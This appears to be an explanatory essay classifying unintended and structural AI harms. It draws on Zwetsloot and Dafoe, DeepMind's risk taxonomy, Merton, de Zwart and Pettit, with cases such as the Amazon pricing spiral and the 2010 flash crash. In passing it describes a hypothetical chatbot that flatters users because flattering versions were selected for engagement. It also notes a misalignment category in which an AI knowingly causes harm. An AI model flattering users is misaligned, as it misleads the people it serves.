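# AI harms that nobody intends, classified by cause

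## What a structural risk from AI is

Unintended harms from artificial intelligence (AI) are those that no developer, user or AI system aims to cause. They range from a self-driving car that misreads the road to a labour market in which thousands of firms, each for sound reasons, replace staff with software. Writers on AI policy call the labour-market case a structural risk. It comes from the situation the actors are in, so changing any one actor's behaviour would change the risk little. The name is recent, but social scientists have studied unintended results for most of a century, and they distinguish several causes that the word "structural" groups together.

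Two kinds of AI system recur in the examples. A large language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. Chatbots run on such models. An AI agent can also use tools, create files, act on the web or hand work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, is the source for both definitions.

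### Misuse, accident and the last step

By 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk sorted it into misuse and accident. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses AI to do harm, usually on purpose, such as by forging a video to disrupt an election. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system does harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car hits something because its model of its surroundings is wrong. People worried about misuse proposed reviewing research before publication and keeping powerful tools from bad actors, while those worried about accidents worked on making systems more robust and easier for humans to inspect.

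Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this way of thinking tends to consider only the last step in the causal chain, which is either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethics guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and its earlier links offer more opportunities to intervene.

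Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railway system before the First World War. Mobilising an army by rail depended on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, that pressure helped turn a crisis made up largely of defensive decisions and uncertainty into a general war. The danger came from the way the timetables limited governments' choices, not from any misuse or failure of the railways. Historians still dispute how much the timetables mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, but the example only has to show that a technology can do great harm while working just as its makers intended.

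Zwetsloot and Dafoe then ask two questions about AI. The first is how it changes the incentives that people face. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack, which requires submarines and missiles that an enemy cannot find and destroy. If AI made it possible to track these weapons, even a state with purely defensive aims might feel pressed to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system were used in the fighting. Nobody has settled how plausible this is. In more everyday examples, markets may drift towards monopoly if AI favours large firms, and privacy erodes if AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell.

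The other question is how existing incentives change what people do with AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carry a high risk of accident, but could imagine the United States building them if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Incentives can also contribute to what looks like a plain accident, such as the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Incentives and technology can reinforce each other, as when an arms race speeds up the deployment of AI and faster deployment intensifies the race. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) treats harmful feedback loops as a separate category, alongside structural causes and causes in AI systems.

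Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural problems by asking what would happen if one actor behaved differently. Misuse would be much less likely if the malicious person had other motives or no access to the tool, and an accident would be much less likely if the engineer were more patient or more competent. A problem is structural if such a change would leave the level of risk basically the same. They compare a structural problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

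This one-actor test is easiest to apply when many actors could replace one another. If one firm in a thousand declines to automate, the other 999 keep automating. The test is harder to apply when there are few actors. In the nuclear example, a state that stopped hunting for its rival's submarines would remove much of the danger on its own, so the case fails the test if read literally. The risk is still structural because rivalry gives that state strong reasons to keep hunting, and would give any other government in its place the same reasons. It therefore helps to ask what another competent and well-meaning actor would do in the same position.

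*AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes structural harms as those for which no individual can be held accountable. Its example is an AI model that forecasts, five years ahead, a 20 per cent fall in maize yields in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop, a loss of 2 per cent of world output. Growers who learn of the forecast might hoard, the price might spike, and the roughly 820 million people worldwide without secure access to food would suffer most. This could happen even if the forecast were correct, and no single grower sets the price. But judging by accountability can lead to a different result from the one-actor test, because one of a hundred firms that all take the same shortcut may deserve blame even if its restraint would have changed nothing.

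### Google DeepMind's definition

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan mentions structural risk but sets it aside. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, describes how the company intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

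They name four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user directs the system to do harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system does harm in a short run of outputs without knowing that it will. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
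- **Structural risks:** several people, organisations or AI systems interact to produce a harm that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented.

The last restates the one-actor test, with AI systems now among the actors. Shah and colleagues later define structural risks by two conditions. The first is that no human or AI intends the harm, which rules out misuse and misalignment. The second is that the cause lasts long enough that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it, which rules out mistakes. The railway example meets the second condition because, although the crisis of 1914 lasted only weeks, governments had years in which to loosen their timetables. The qualifier "in principle" matters because there can be time to act without anyone whose job it is to act.

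Shah and colleagues' examples include AI companions that distract people from human relationships, a whole society's reliance on one AI assistant for moral decisions, and a gradual transfer of political and economic responsibility to machines. Some of these fit the definition badly. For example, a person can escape much of the harm from an AI companion by spending less time with it, without anyone else's help. Shah and colleagues do warn that their four areas overlap and leave gaps. They drew up the areas to group harms that call for similar remedies.

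The remedies that structural risks need are also the reason the plan leaves them out. Each risk often needs its own approach, and what should count as a solution may itself be a political question. Many require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. Better alignment techniques would still help somewhat, because regulators could then require models to follow loosely worded rules. This division of labour is reasonable, but a company could carry out the whole plan and leave most of the work on structural risks to others.

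Bengio and colleagues similarly divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They define systemic risks as those that arise from how AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from its capabilities. As worded, this definition leaves out the effect of structures on AI. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

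### Whether "accident" already covers negligence

Krueger (2023) attacks the old division more harshly in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He argues that calling such a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the technology, although they should have known better and some almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that they wanted the disaster, whereas Krueger thinks most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to the world for a large personal benefit.

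Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. For example, a factory may save money by polluting a river, which harms the people downstream. Krueger expects developers to deploy AI recklessly, without properly accounting for such costs, unless regulation stops them. He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI to be structural, and compares it to climate change.

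Rohin Shah, later the first author of DeepMind's plan, interpreted the two words the opposite way. He replied that people blame a company for accidents involving a product it has released, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Calling a harm "structural" excuses those involved, he argued, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still objected that "accident" suggests the remedy is for developers to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them towards less caution.

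Part of the disagreement is about connotation and probably can't be resolved. Steven Byrnes, another participant, noted that the US commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station, assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted a word for a catastrophe that the people who switched on an AI system did not want. Krueger replied that "a known side-effect is not an accident", though he later explained that he objected mainly to treating "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy. Byrnes agreed with him on that point. Neither word fits a case in which two countries each use AI to win a war and the crossfire wipes out humanity.

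Definitions of "accident" still differ. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the term for failures that happen despite good intentions and reasonable safety practices, which leaves failures caused by negligent developers without a category, much as Krueger feared. Zwetsloot and Dafoe require only that the system behave in unintended ways, however careful its developers were. Their broader definition is better for sorting harms by cause because it separates what happened from who was at fault.

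It can be hard to find anyone at fault. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice. Its historical evidence is three technological disasters, which cannot show how often the same dynamics end well. But if the argument is even partly right, Krueger was right to worry about relying on more care as the remedy.

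### A kind of risk or a way of looking at any risk

Krueger's estimate that most existential risk from AI is structural assumes that structural risks can be counted separately from others. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, the primer by Whittlestone and a co-author that he recommended to his readers, advises against this. It treats structure mainly as a perspective that one can take on any risk, not as a fixed list of risks. If propagandists use a published language model to mass-produce falsehoods, that is misuse, but it also has a structural cause, because researchers had career reasons to publish the model. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would reduce it compared with other measures.

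Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of a structural "perspective", but others soon treated it as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. One argument for the category is that it covers cases that neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes. For example, competent firms with no ill will may hand control to AI systems step by step because they cannot otherwise keep up with their rivals. Whittlestone and her co-author accept such cases, and grant that structural risks could be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important, as long as the boundary is acknowledged to be vague. The co-author later doubted that the category was useful. Things go wrong through ill intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it is unclear what it means for a harm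 to be "mostly" one of them.

The two readings conflict less than this suggests. Any harm can have structural causes to some degree, and "structural risk" is a fair name for cases where those causes are so strong that no single actor could help much by acting differently. But both readings leave the causes mostly unspecified. "Incentives" covers a hurried engineer, a price war and an arms race, and some unintended harms come from ignorance and have little to do with incentives.

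Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted AI policy to draw on social scientists and historians, who have long studied how segregation, climate change and war come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. Three such scholars distinguish the causes in more detail. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions have unforeseen results, and listed several reasons, including ignorance and error. He dealt mostly with isolated acts, not with how acts fit together into systems. The French sociologist Raymond Boudon and the American economist Thomas Schelling, writing mainly in the 1970s, studied what many people's actions produce together. Boudon described combined results that the actors had not aimed for. Schelling built simple models of how individual choices add up, including one in which neighbourhoods segregate sharply although each resident has only a mild preference about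 neighbours. None of this work is about AI, so assigning an AI case to one of these causes requires an argument each time.

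## What it means to say that nobody intended a harm

An actor can foresee a harm without intending it. Merton's 1936 article was about *unanticipated* consequences, but most later writers use *unintended* and treat the two words as synonyms. Anyone looking for the cause of a harm needs to know whether an actor aimed at it, whether they foresaw it, and whether they wanted it, and the answers can differ.

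A person intends a result if it is the goal of the action or a step towards the goal. To foresee a result is to think of it beforehand as a real possibility, and to want it is to be glad if it happens. A manager who dismisses half the staff to save a failing company intends the dismissals without wanting them. A doctor who prescribes a drug foresees its side effects but does not intend them. Some unintended results are welcome. *Accounting for Unintended Consequences in IS Research* (Benbya, Strich and Trieu, 2025), a review of work on information systems, mentions electronic prescriptions, which gave pharmacists more responsibility and more professional influence.

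One test of whether someone intended a result is whether their plan would have failed without it. Moral philosophers compare two bomber pilots who expect to kill the same number of civilians. One bombs a city to terrorise its people, and the raid fails if everyone reaches the shelters. The other bombs a munitions factory, and the raid still succeeds if the people living nearby are away. Only the first pilot intends the deaths. Philosophers disagree about how much this difference matters morally, but it matters for explanation, because the deaths explain why the first pilot flew but not why the second did.

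A harm can be unintended as a whole even when each part of it was intended. For example, a firm that replaces staff with software to cut its wage bill intends the redundancies, since without them it would save nothing. It does not intend a rise in national unemployment, and would be just as well off if all its former staff found work the next day.

### Harms that people foresee and accept

The political scientist Frank de Zwart combines intention and foresight in a table:

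| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Anticipated** | The actor aims at the result and foresees it | The actor foresees the result and accepts it without aiming at it |
| **Unanticipated** | Empty | The result takes the actor by surprise |

The box for results that are intended but not anticipated is empty because people cannot aim at something that has never occurred to them. This holds only if "anticipated" means that the actor saw the result as a real possibility, however unlikely. For example, a footballer who shoots from the halfway line intends to score but expects to miss. The same meaning should apply to side effects, so someone who sees a one-in-twenty chance of doing harm and goes ahead has anticipated the harm.

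In an article on the European Union's foreign policy, de Zwart and Pomorska divide unintended effects further. Welcome effects are "bonuses" if the actor foresaw them and "windfalls" if not. Unwelcome effects are "trade-offs" if the actor foresaw them and "accidents" if not. Their use of "accident" is therefore narrower than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's and closer to Krueger's.

De Zwart complains that writers who treat "unintended" and "unanticipated" as one idea overlook the trade-offs. Their readers presume that the people in charge did not know what would happen, and look for the ignorance or error that kept them from knowing. But people who foresaw a harm chose to go ahead, and that choice needs explaining. They may have thought that doing nothing would be worse, or not cared, or gambled. One encyclopedia of political science, for example, lists tunnel vision and growing bureaucracy among the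 "unintended consequences" of managing organisations by performance targets. Management handbooks describe both problems at length, so the managers who set the targets had probably heard of them.

The confusion also benefits scholars, who look clever when they discover what policymakers missed, and policymakers, who avoid a painful discussion of what they knew. De Zwart's best example is Daniel Ellsberg's work on the Vietnam War. Most Americans believed that a series of small steps, each of which promised success, had drawn their country into a quagmire. Ellsberg, who had worked on the war as a government analyst, found that civilian and military specialists had told successive presidents in striking detail where the steps would lead. The presidents went ahead anyway, presumably because the alternatives looked worse in the short run. *Unintended by Design*, a paper on technology design, similarly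 argues that people use the phrase "unintended consequences" to dismiss ethical and political concerns.

None of this justifies presuming that the people in charge always knew. De Zwart accepts that each case needs its own evidence, and he examines China's one-child policy most closely.

In 2010, about 118 boys were born in China for every 100 girls, compared with the usual ratio of roughly 105. Many couples wanted a son, and when the state limited them to one child, they made sure it was a boy. No couple planned the national ratio or could have changed it noticeably. If the shortage of girls is simply the sum of millions of household decisions, it is not surprising that the households failed to foresee it.

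The government's position was different, because it chose the policy and had officials whose job was to work out the effects. De Zwart relies on a history of the policy by the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who found that the policy's makers and other officials anticipated a shortage of girls. Party propagandists knew that rural couples might abandon or kill infant daughters. Rural officials had instructions to teach people that girls were worth as much as boys. The government also kept the sex ratio out of public debate and forbade scholars to address it.

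The ban is strong evidence that officials foresaw a shortage, since a government does not suppress a topic it has never considered. It cannot show how large a problem they expected, though, and by stifling research they made the size of the shortage harder to estimate. Even an official who missed the problem at the start could hardly have missed it after decades of skewed births, and keeping the policy after that meant knowingly accepting the side effect. A company that keeps selling a product after learning that it harms people also knowingly accepts the harm.

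### Developers who warn of a danger they help to create

An AI developer that publishes a warning about its own technology appears to belong in the same category as the Chinese officials. Google DeepMind is a clear example. It is trying to build AGI, and its safety plan names structural harms but leaves them largely to others. If one of those harms occurred, the company would not have aimed at it, but could hardly call it a surprise.

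A developer might object that it warned of a possibility, whereas the doctor and the officials knew roughly what to expect. The footballer's case shows that low probability is no defence, but having foreseen the harm only vaguely is a better one. Ellsberg's presidents had detailed advice about a particular war. A developer may know that AI could do great damage without knowing which system will do it or how, so it can anticipate the kind of harm and still be surprised by the event. Suppose a company warns that criminals might misuse its model, and a criminal later gets past a safeguard that every tester thought sound. The company knowingly accepted the general risk, but that safeguard failed because of an error.

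Many developers would instead argue that less careful rivals would build the technology anyway, and that it is better to have cautious people at the front. This is de Zwart's lesser evil. Whether the argument is true depends on how rivals would respond. Either way, it explains why the developer went ahead, but the harm is still one that the developer foresaw and accepted.

A sceptic could also doubt that the warnings are sincere, since talk of great danger makes a product sound powerful. Public statements are evidence of what a company's leaders believe, but their conduct is usually better evidence. For example, leaders who delay a profitable release because of a danger probably believe the danger is real.

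De Zwart goes too far in treating lack of foresight as more or less a given wherever many people act separately. Economists can publish forecasts of unemployment, and the firms automating can read them. Each firm may foresee total unemployment quite accurately and also see that holding back would change almost nothing except its own profits. Robert Work's remark about autonomous weapons has the same form. Foresight is therefore a poor test of whether a harm is structural, and better forecasts will not prevent a harm that everyone involved already expects.

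### Baert's five dimensions

The sociologist Patrick Baert proposed in 1991 that unintended consequences differ in five ways. Cristiano (2001), in *Males involuntarios* ("involuntary evils"), summarises them as follows:

- **Reach:** the result falls on the people who acted, on other people, or on a wider group or system.
- **Value:** the people who acted find the result desirable, undesirable or neutral.
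- **Relation to the aim:** the result fulfils the original aim, frustrates it, or does neither.
- **Foresight:** the result was not expected, or people expected a result that never came.
- **Timing:** the result appears during the action or after it.

Benbya and colleagues instead describe the fourth dimension as a range of predictability, from results people anticipated but still found surprising to results they did not foresee. Neither version has a clear place for harms that people foresaw and calmly accepted, so de Zwart's table is more useful for classifying those.

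Who suffers the harm matters a great deal for AI, because people have much less reason to notice and stop a harmful action when the harm falls on others. Research in Benbya and colleagues' review found that when humans and machines moderated an online community together, they reduced harassment inside it but increased harassment of neighbouring communities, so a moderator who watched only the first community would have counted this as a success.

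People tend to notice a harm sooner when it interferes with the system's aim. Ma and colleagues, also in the review, found that labels on news stories recommended by AI reduced belief in true news and did not reduce belief in false news. Anyone who measured whether the labels worked would have discovered this. A harm that leaves the aim untouched is harder to detect, because an AI system can do exactly what its buyer paid for while damaging something the buyer never measures. The buyer's figures will look good for as long as the damage continues. The problem is worse when the harm takes time to appear, because many people may depend on the system by then.

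Whether an effect is good or bad also matters, but knowing this reveals little about its cause. Cristiano points out that calling an effect harmful requires a standpoint, which may come from the wishes of the people involved, a theory of how a society ought to function, or the analyst's own morals. Most people presumably dislike inflation, for instance, but some do not, and some economists deny that it is always a bad sign. AI companions raise the same difficulty, since a user may be delighted with a relationship that worries everyone else. People can disagree about whether an effect is a harm even when they agree entirely about how it came about.

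Cristiano also questions the assumption in much of this work that people act by setting a goal, weighing the options and deciding. Following the sociologist Anthony Giddens, he argues that most everyday conduct is routine, with little conscious deliberation. A clerk who approves a program's recommendation for the hundredth time that week may have no view about what will follow. In such a case "nobody intended the harm" is true in a weaker sense, because nobody was thinking about any consequences.

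Benbya and colleagues found 15 papers in leading information-systems journals that focused on unintended consequences, four of them about algorithmic systems. Many papers in the wider review did not specify who had not intended a consequence, or for whom it was unintended.

### When a company decides what none of its directors would

Deciding who intended a harm is harder when the actor is an organisation. Suppose a company has three directors, and its rules allow it to release an AI model only if the model has passed its safety tests, its safeguards against misuse are strong enough, and the company can withdraw it quickly. The directors vote on each condition, and the company releases the model if each condition gets a majority.

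| | Tests passed? | Safeguards strong enough? | Quick withdrawal possible? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Under the rule, the company releases the model, even though every director opposes the release because each thinks that one condition has failed. This happens because a different pair of directors forms the majority on each condition, and nobody belongs to all three pairs.

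The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives an example with the same pattern of votes, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already found a milder form in courts. In their cases, a verdict depended on two questions. Two of the three judges answered yes to each question, but only one answered yes to both, so the direct vote went 2 to 1 against the verdict.

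A group in this position can follow its members' majority view on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule the majority. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no systematic procedure solves such problems in general.

A stricter voting rule does help in the directors' case. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, shows that if a decision requires all of *K* conditions, the result cannot contradict a unanimous "no" when each condition needs more than a 1 − 1/*K* share of the votes. For three conditions, that is more than two thirds. If all three pass, fewer than a third of the voters rejected each one, so at least one voter accepted all three and favours release. On a board of three, however, "more than two thirds" means everyone, so any director could block a release by rejecting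 one condition. The remedy also depends on a simple decision rule. If a company instead required any three of four conditions, every method that settles the conditions separately could overturn a unanimous view, unless it let one person decide everything.

The premise-by-premise rule has some justification, since two directors may well be right about the safety tests and the third wrong. But three narrow majorities are weak support for a decision that needs all three conditions to hold. Suppose that each director judges each condition correctly four times in five, independently of the others, and that each condition was as likely to hold as not before the vote. A 2-to-1 vote in favour then means an 80 per cent chance that the condition holds. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

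The conflict can also build up over time. Pettit imagines a political party whose members vote in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to spend more on everything else. A different majority carries each vote, and each member's views are consistent, but the party has committed to spending it cannot pay for. If the party instead treats its earlier votes as binding, it must make a decision in September that most members oppose. A company that adopts a launch date at one meeting and a testing policy at another could end up in the same position.

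Pettit concludes that a group which keeps its judgments consistent in this way has intentions of its own. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had held that talk of a group's beliefs or intentions is only an indirect way of describing its members. On his view, to say that a class of workers is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most of the workers are. The directors are a counterexample, since the company decides to release the model though none of them favours it. Pettit argues that the company's decisions follow from its own earlier judgments and may differ from what its members think. He does not claim that it has a consciousness separate from theirs.

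Whether this amounts to a mind is debatable, but the example shows that a company can aim at a release that no director favours. This does not mean that the company aims at any harm the release may do. A company and its directors can also differ in what they foresee. Each director expected trouble from a different source, while the company officially found that all three conditions held. An investigator who read only the final decision would wrongly conclude that nobody foresaw the harm, although each director had foreseen part of it.

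### Organised groups and markets

The directors' result came from a voting rule that the company can change, and a body has to answer for the decision. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that certain organised groups can bear responsibility beyond that of their members.

A market has no such procedure. Pettit contrasts groups that reason together with collections of people, such as the pedestrians on a street. Such a collection can still produce a pattern. Friedrich Hayek, the economist, gives the example of a path through a wood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* retells. The first walker picks the easiest way through and flattens the undergrowth a little, which makes the same route slightly easier for the next walker. In time there is a path that nobody designed. The walkers never voted, even on the separate steps, and they have no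 rule to amend. *Unintended Consequences* (Elster, 1989) describes a version in which people's separate actions interfere with one another and produce something that none of them intended.

Both kinds of case can occur in AI. When a developer releases a model, an organisation has made a decision, even if its staff disagreed about it. When thousands of employers adopt the model and the demand for clerical work falls, each employer has made a decision, but nobody has made one for the whole market. Some cases lie in between. If the employers belong to a trade association that recommends the model, part of the result can be traced to the association's decision.

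### Purposes that belong to nobody

A market has no plans of its own, though it is easy to describe one as if it did. The social theorist Jon Elster criticised a scholarly form of this habit, functional explanation, which explains a practice by the benefits it brings. He objected that Marxist writers in particular explain events by the interests of capital, and so "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor".

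One of their claims was that capitalists keep a reserve of unemployed workers in order to hold wages down. To do this, each employer would have to stop hiring while extra workers still brought in more than they cost. That employer would bear the whole loss, while rival firms would get most of the benefit from lower wages. So even if unemployment serves employers as a class, an individual employer may have no reason to create it.

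The same reasoning applies to the suggestion that firms adopt AI to weaken workers' bargaining power across the economy. A firm keeps what it saves on its own wage bill, which may be reason enough to automate, but other firms would receive most of the benefit of a general fall in wages. Wages may well fall, and employers may welcome it, but this would not explain why any of them adopted AI.

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that a benefit can explain a practice if the benefit brings the practice about through some mechanism. He said this can happen when people see the benefit and act to obtain it, or when a process of selection, as in Darwin's theory, preserves whatever happens to bring the benefit.

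In his later work, Merton suggested that the Hopi rain dance, which does not bring rain, strengthens the identity of the group. That may be true, but it does not explain why people perform the dance unless they know about this effect or something preserves dances that have it. His account of corrupt political machines in American cities is more convincing because it includes a mechanism. The local boss gave jobs, favours and protection to people who repaid him with their support, and both sides knew what they were getting.

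A chatbot that flatters its users shows how the two mechanisms could work in AI. Suppose flattery keeps people talking, and this makes money for the company. If managers noticed the connection and asked for more flattery, they intended it. But the company might instead have tried hundreds of versions of the chatbot and kept the ones users talked to longest. It would then have kept flattering versions even if nobody there knew what those versions had in common, and the profit would explain the flattery even though nobody aimed at it. A third possibility is that the developers trained the model on answers that human raters preferred, and the raters liked compliments. This would also be selection, but for the raters' approval, so the extra profit would be a side effect and would not explain the flattery.

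Evidence of intention would be in instructions and internal messages, and evidence of selection would be in records of which versions the company tried and how it chose between them. A better test of selection would be to change the criterion and see whether the flattery fades. Without such evidence, selection is easy to assume and hard to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against theorists who take for granted that some process of selection weeds out behaviour that does not serve people's interests.

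Some explanations don't depend on individual motives. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States during the 1990s, and criminologists could learn something important by showing that a fall in the number of young men was the cause, even if they never learned the criminals' motives. Economists could likewise show that AI had reduced employment without knowing why each firm adopted it. A claim that firms adopted AI *in order to* reduce employment is different because it attributes a purpose. It is true only if someone had that purpose or a process of selection had the same effect.

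## Harm from ignorance and error

In his 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, Merton observed that almost every major social thinker had discussed unforeseen results, under names ranging from Providence to the dialectic, but nobody had analysed them systematically. He counted something as a consequence of an action only if it would not have happened without that action. He also warned that people revise their account of what they intended afterwards, as when a rider falls off his horse and says he was dismounting.

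He gave five reasons why people fail to foresee what their actions will do. They may lack the necessary knowledge (ignorance) or make a mistake (error). They may want an immediate result so much that they do not think about later ones, or hold values that demand an action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction may also change the behaviour it describes. Ignorance and error are the most familiar of the five and the easiest to confuse with each other. Ignorant actors lack a fact, while mistaken actors have it but overlook it or draw the wrong conclusion from it.

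### What the actor did not know

Explaining an unforeseen harm by ignorance requires identifying which fact was missing and why nobody had it. Merton pointed out that when we say people would have foreseen a result if they had known enough, "enough" just means enough to foresee the result. That is true of every surprise, so it doesn't explain any particular one. If a company says it released a harmful product because it did not know about the harm, it has only repeated that the harm was unforeseen.

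Harm can be hard to foresee partly because the same act does not always have the same result. People who study human behaviour usually find a range of results, and at best can say how likely each one is. Past cases are the only guide to the next one, but no two are quite alike, and a small difference can matter a great deal.

Developers usually build some randomness into chatbots' answers, so they may be able to estimate how often a chatbot will give dangerous advice without knowing who will receive it. Suppose a developer finds dangerous advice in one out of 100,000 test answers, and the chatbot gives ten million answers a day. The developer can expect about a hundred dangerous answers a day. This estimate may be wrong if the public asks different questions from the testers.

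People also act in ignorance because knowledge takes time and effort to acquire. They often have to act before they know everything relevant, and they can't use the effort they spend on prediction for anything else. Merton wrote that a society in which everyone worked on social planning would be as impractical as one in which everyone did laundry. He rejected calls for action without thought, but he accepted that someone who waits for certainty will, like Hamlet, never act.

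Some ignorance is therefore reasonable. But a developer has little reason to pay for another month of testing if other people would bear most of the possible harm. Its incentives are then one cause of its ignorance, even though the ignorance is genuine.

Merton attributed some unexpected results to chance. So many forces and circumstances produce these results that even a rough prediction would require exact knowledge of many details. He suggested that they should perhaps be kept apart from ignorance, since nobody could obtain that knowledge, whatever the actor happens to know. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists complexity as a separate cause. The distinction is useful in practice because further research can remedy ignorance but may do little about complexity.

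### Two booksellers on Amazon

In April 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book about how fruit flies develop. Amazon listed 15 used copies, the cheapest at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he kept reloading the page until he could see the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied each price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, and after *n* rounds a price that started at *p* had become

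*p* × 1.268ⁿ

At one round a day, that doubles the price roughly every three days. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Then, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), profnath noticed. It cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's price followed, falling to $134.97. If the spiral started from about those prices, it would have taken about 51 rounds, or seven weeks, to peak.

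Each rule makes sense separately. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer, and planned to buy the book elsewhere once someone ordered it. It would therefore have needed a price well above its rival's. Either rule would have been harmless against a rival with a fixed price, and two sellers who each undercut the other by 0.17 per cent would have sent the price slowly towards zero. The price kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one, which neither seller could have learned from its own program.

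Anyone could have found out what the sellers did not know. Both prices were public, and Eisen worked out both rules in a few days without seeing either program. Merton's point about the effort of acquiring knowledge explains why the sellers had not done the same. One had received about 8,000 customer ratings in the previous year and the other about 125,000, and businesses of that size cannot watch every listing. But setting a maximum price would have taken almost no effort, and it would have protected them even if they knew nothing about each other.

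The case did little or no harm, but it is a useful example because its cause is so clear. It isn't structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because either seller could have ended it alone, and one did. Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high, which is a different problem because it can happen without anyone overlooking anything.

### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The trading programs involved were mostly simple by the standards of AI, but a great many of them were reacting to one another in fractions of a second. Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated the crash together, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) is the official account.

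Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it held. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took 20 minutes. When the company had made a similar sale before, using methods that also took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

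High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very fast and try not to hold much for long, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the mutual fund's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

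The fall spread to ordinary shares through traders who profit from price differences between markets. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, which removed still more buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share and others at $100,000. By then an automatic safeguard had halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, and its price had begun to recover. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

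To predict the timing and depth of this crash, someone would have needed to know the rules of hundreds of trading programs, what each firm held, and the order in which their instructions would arrive. No firm could have obtained that knowledge, and rivals had good reasons to keep it secret. In that respect the crash fits Merton's idea of a chance result. But the mutual fund's program also made a crash more likely by mistakenly treating a high volume of trading as a sign that there were plenty of willing buyers. This is often true, but it was badly wrong that afternoon. An engineer could have foreseen that such a program might one day drive down the price it was selling at.

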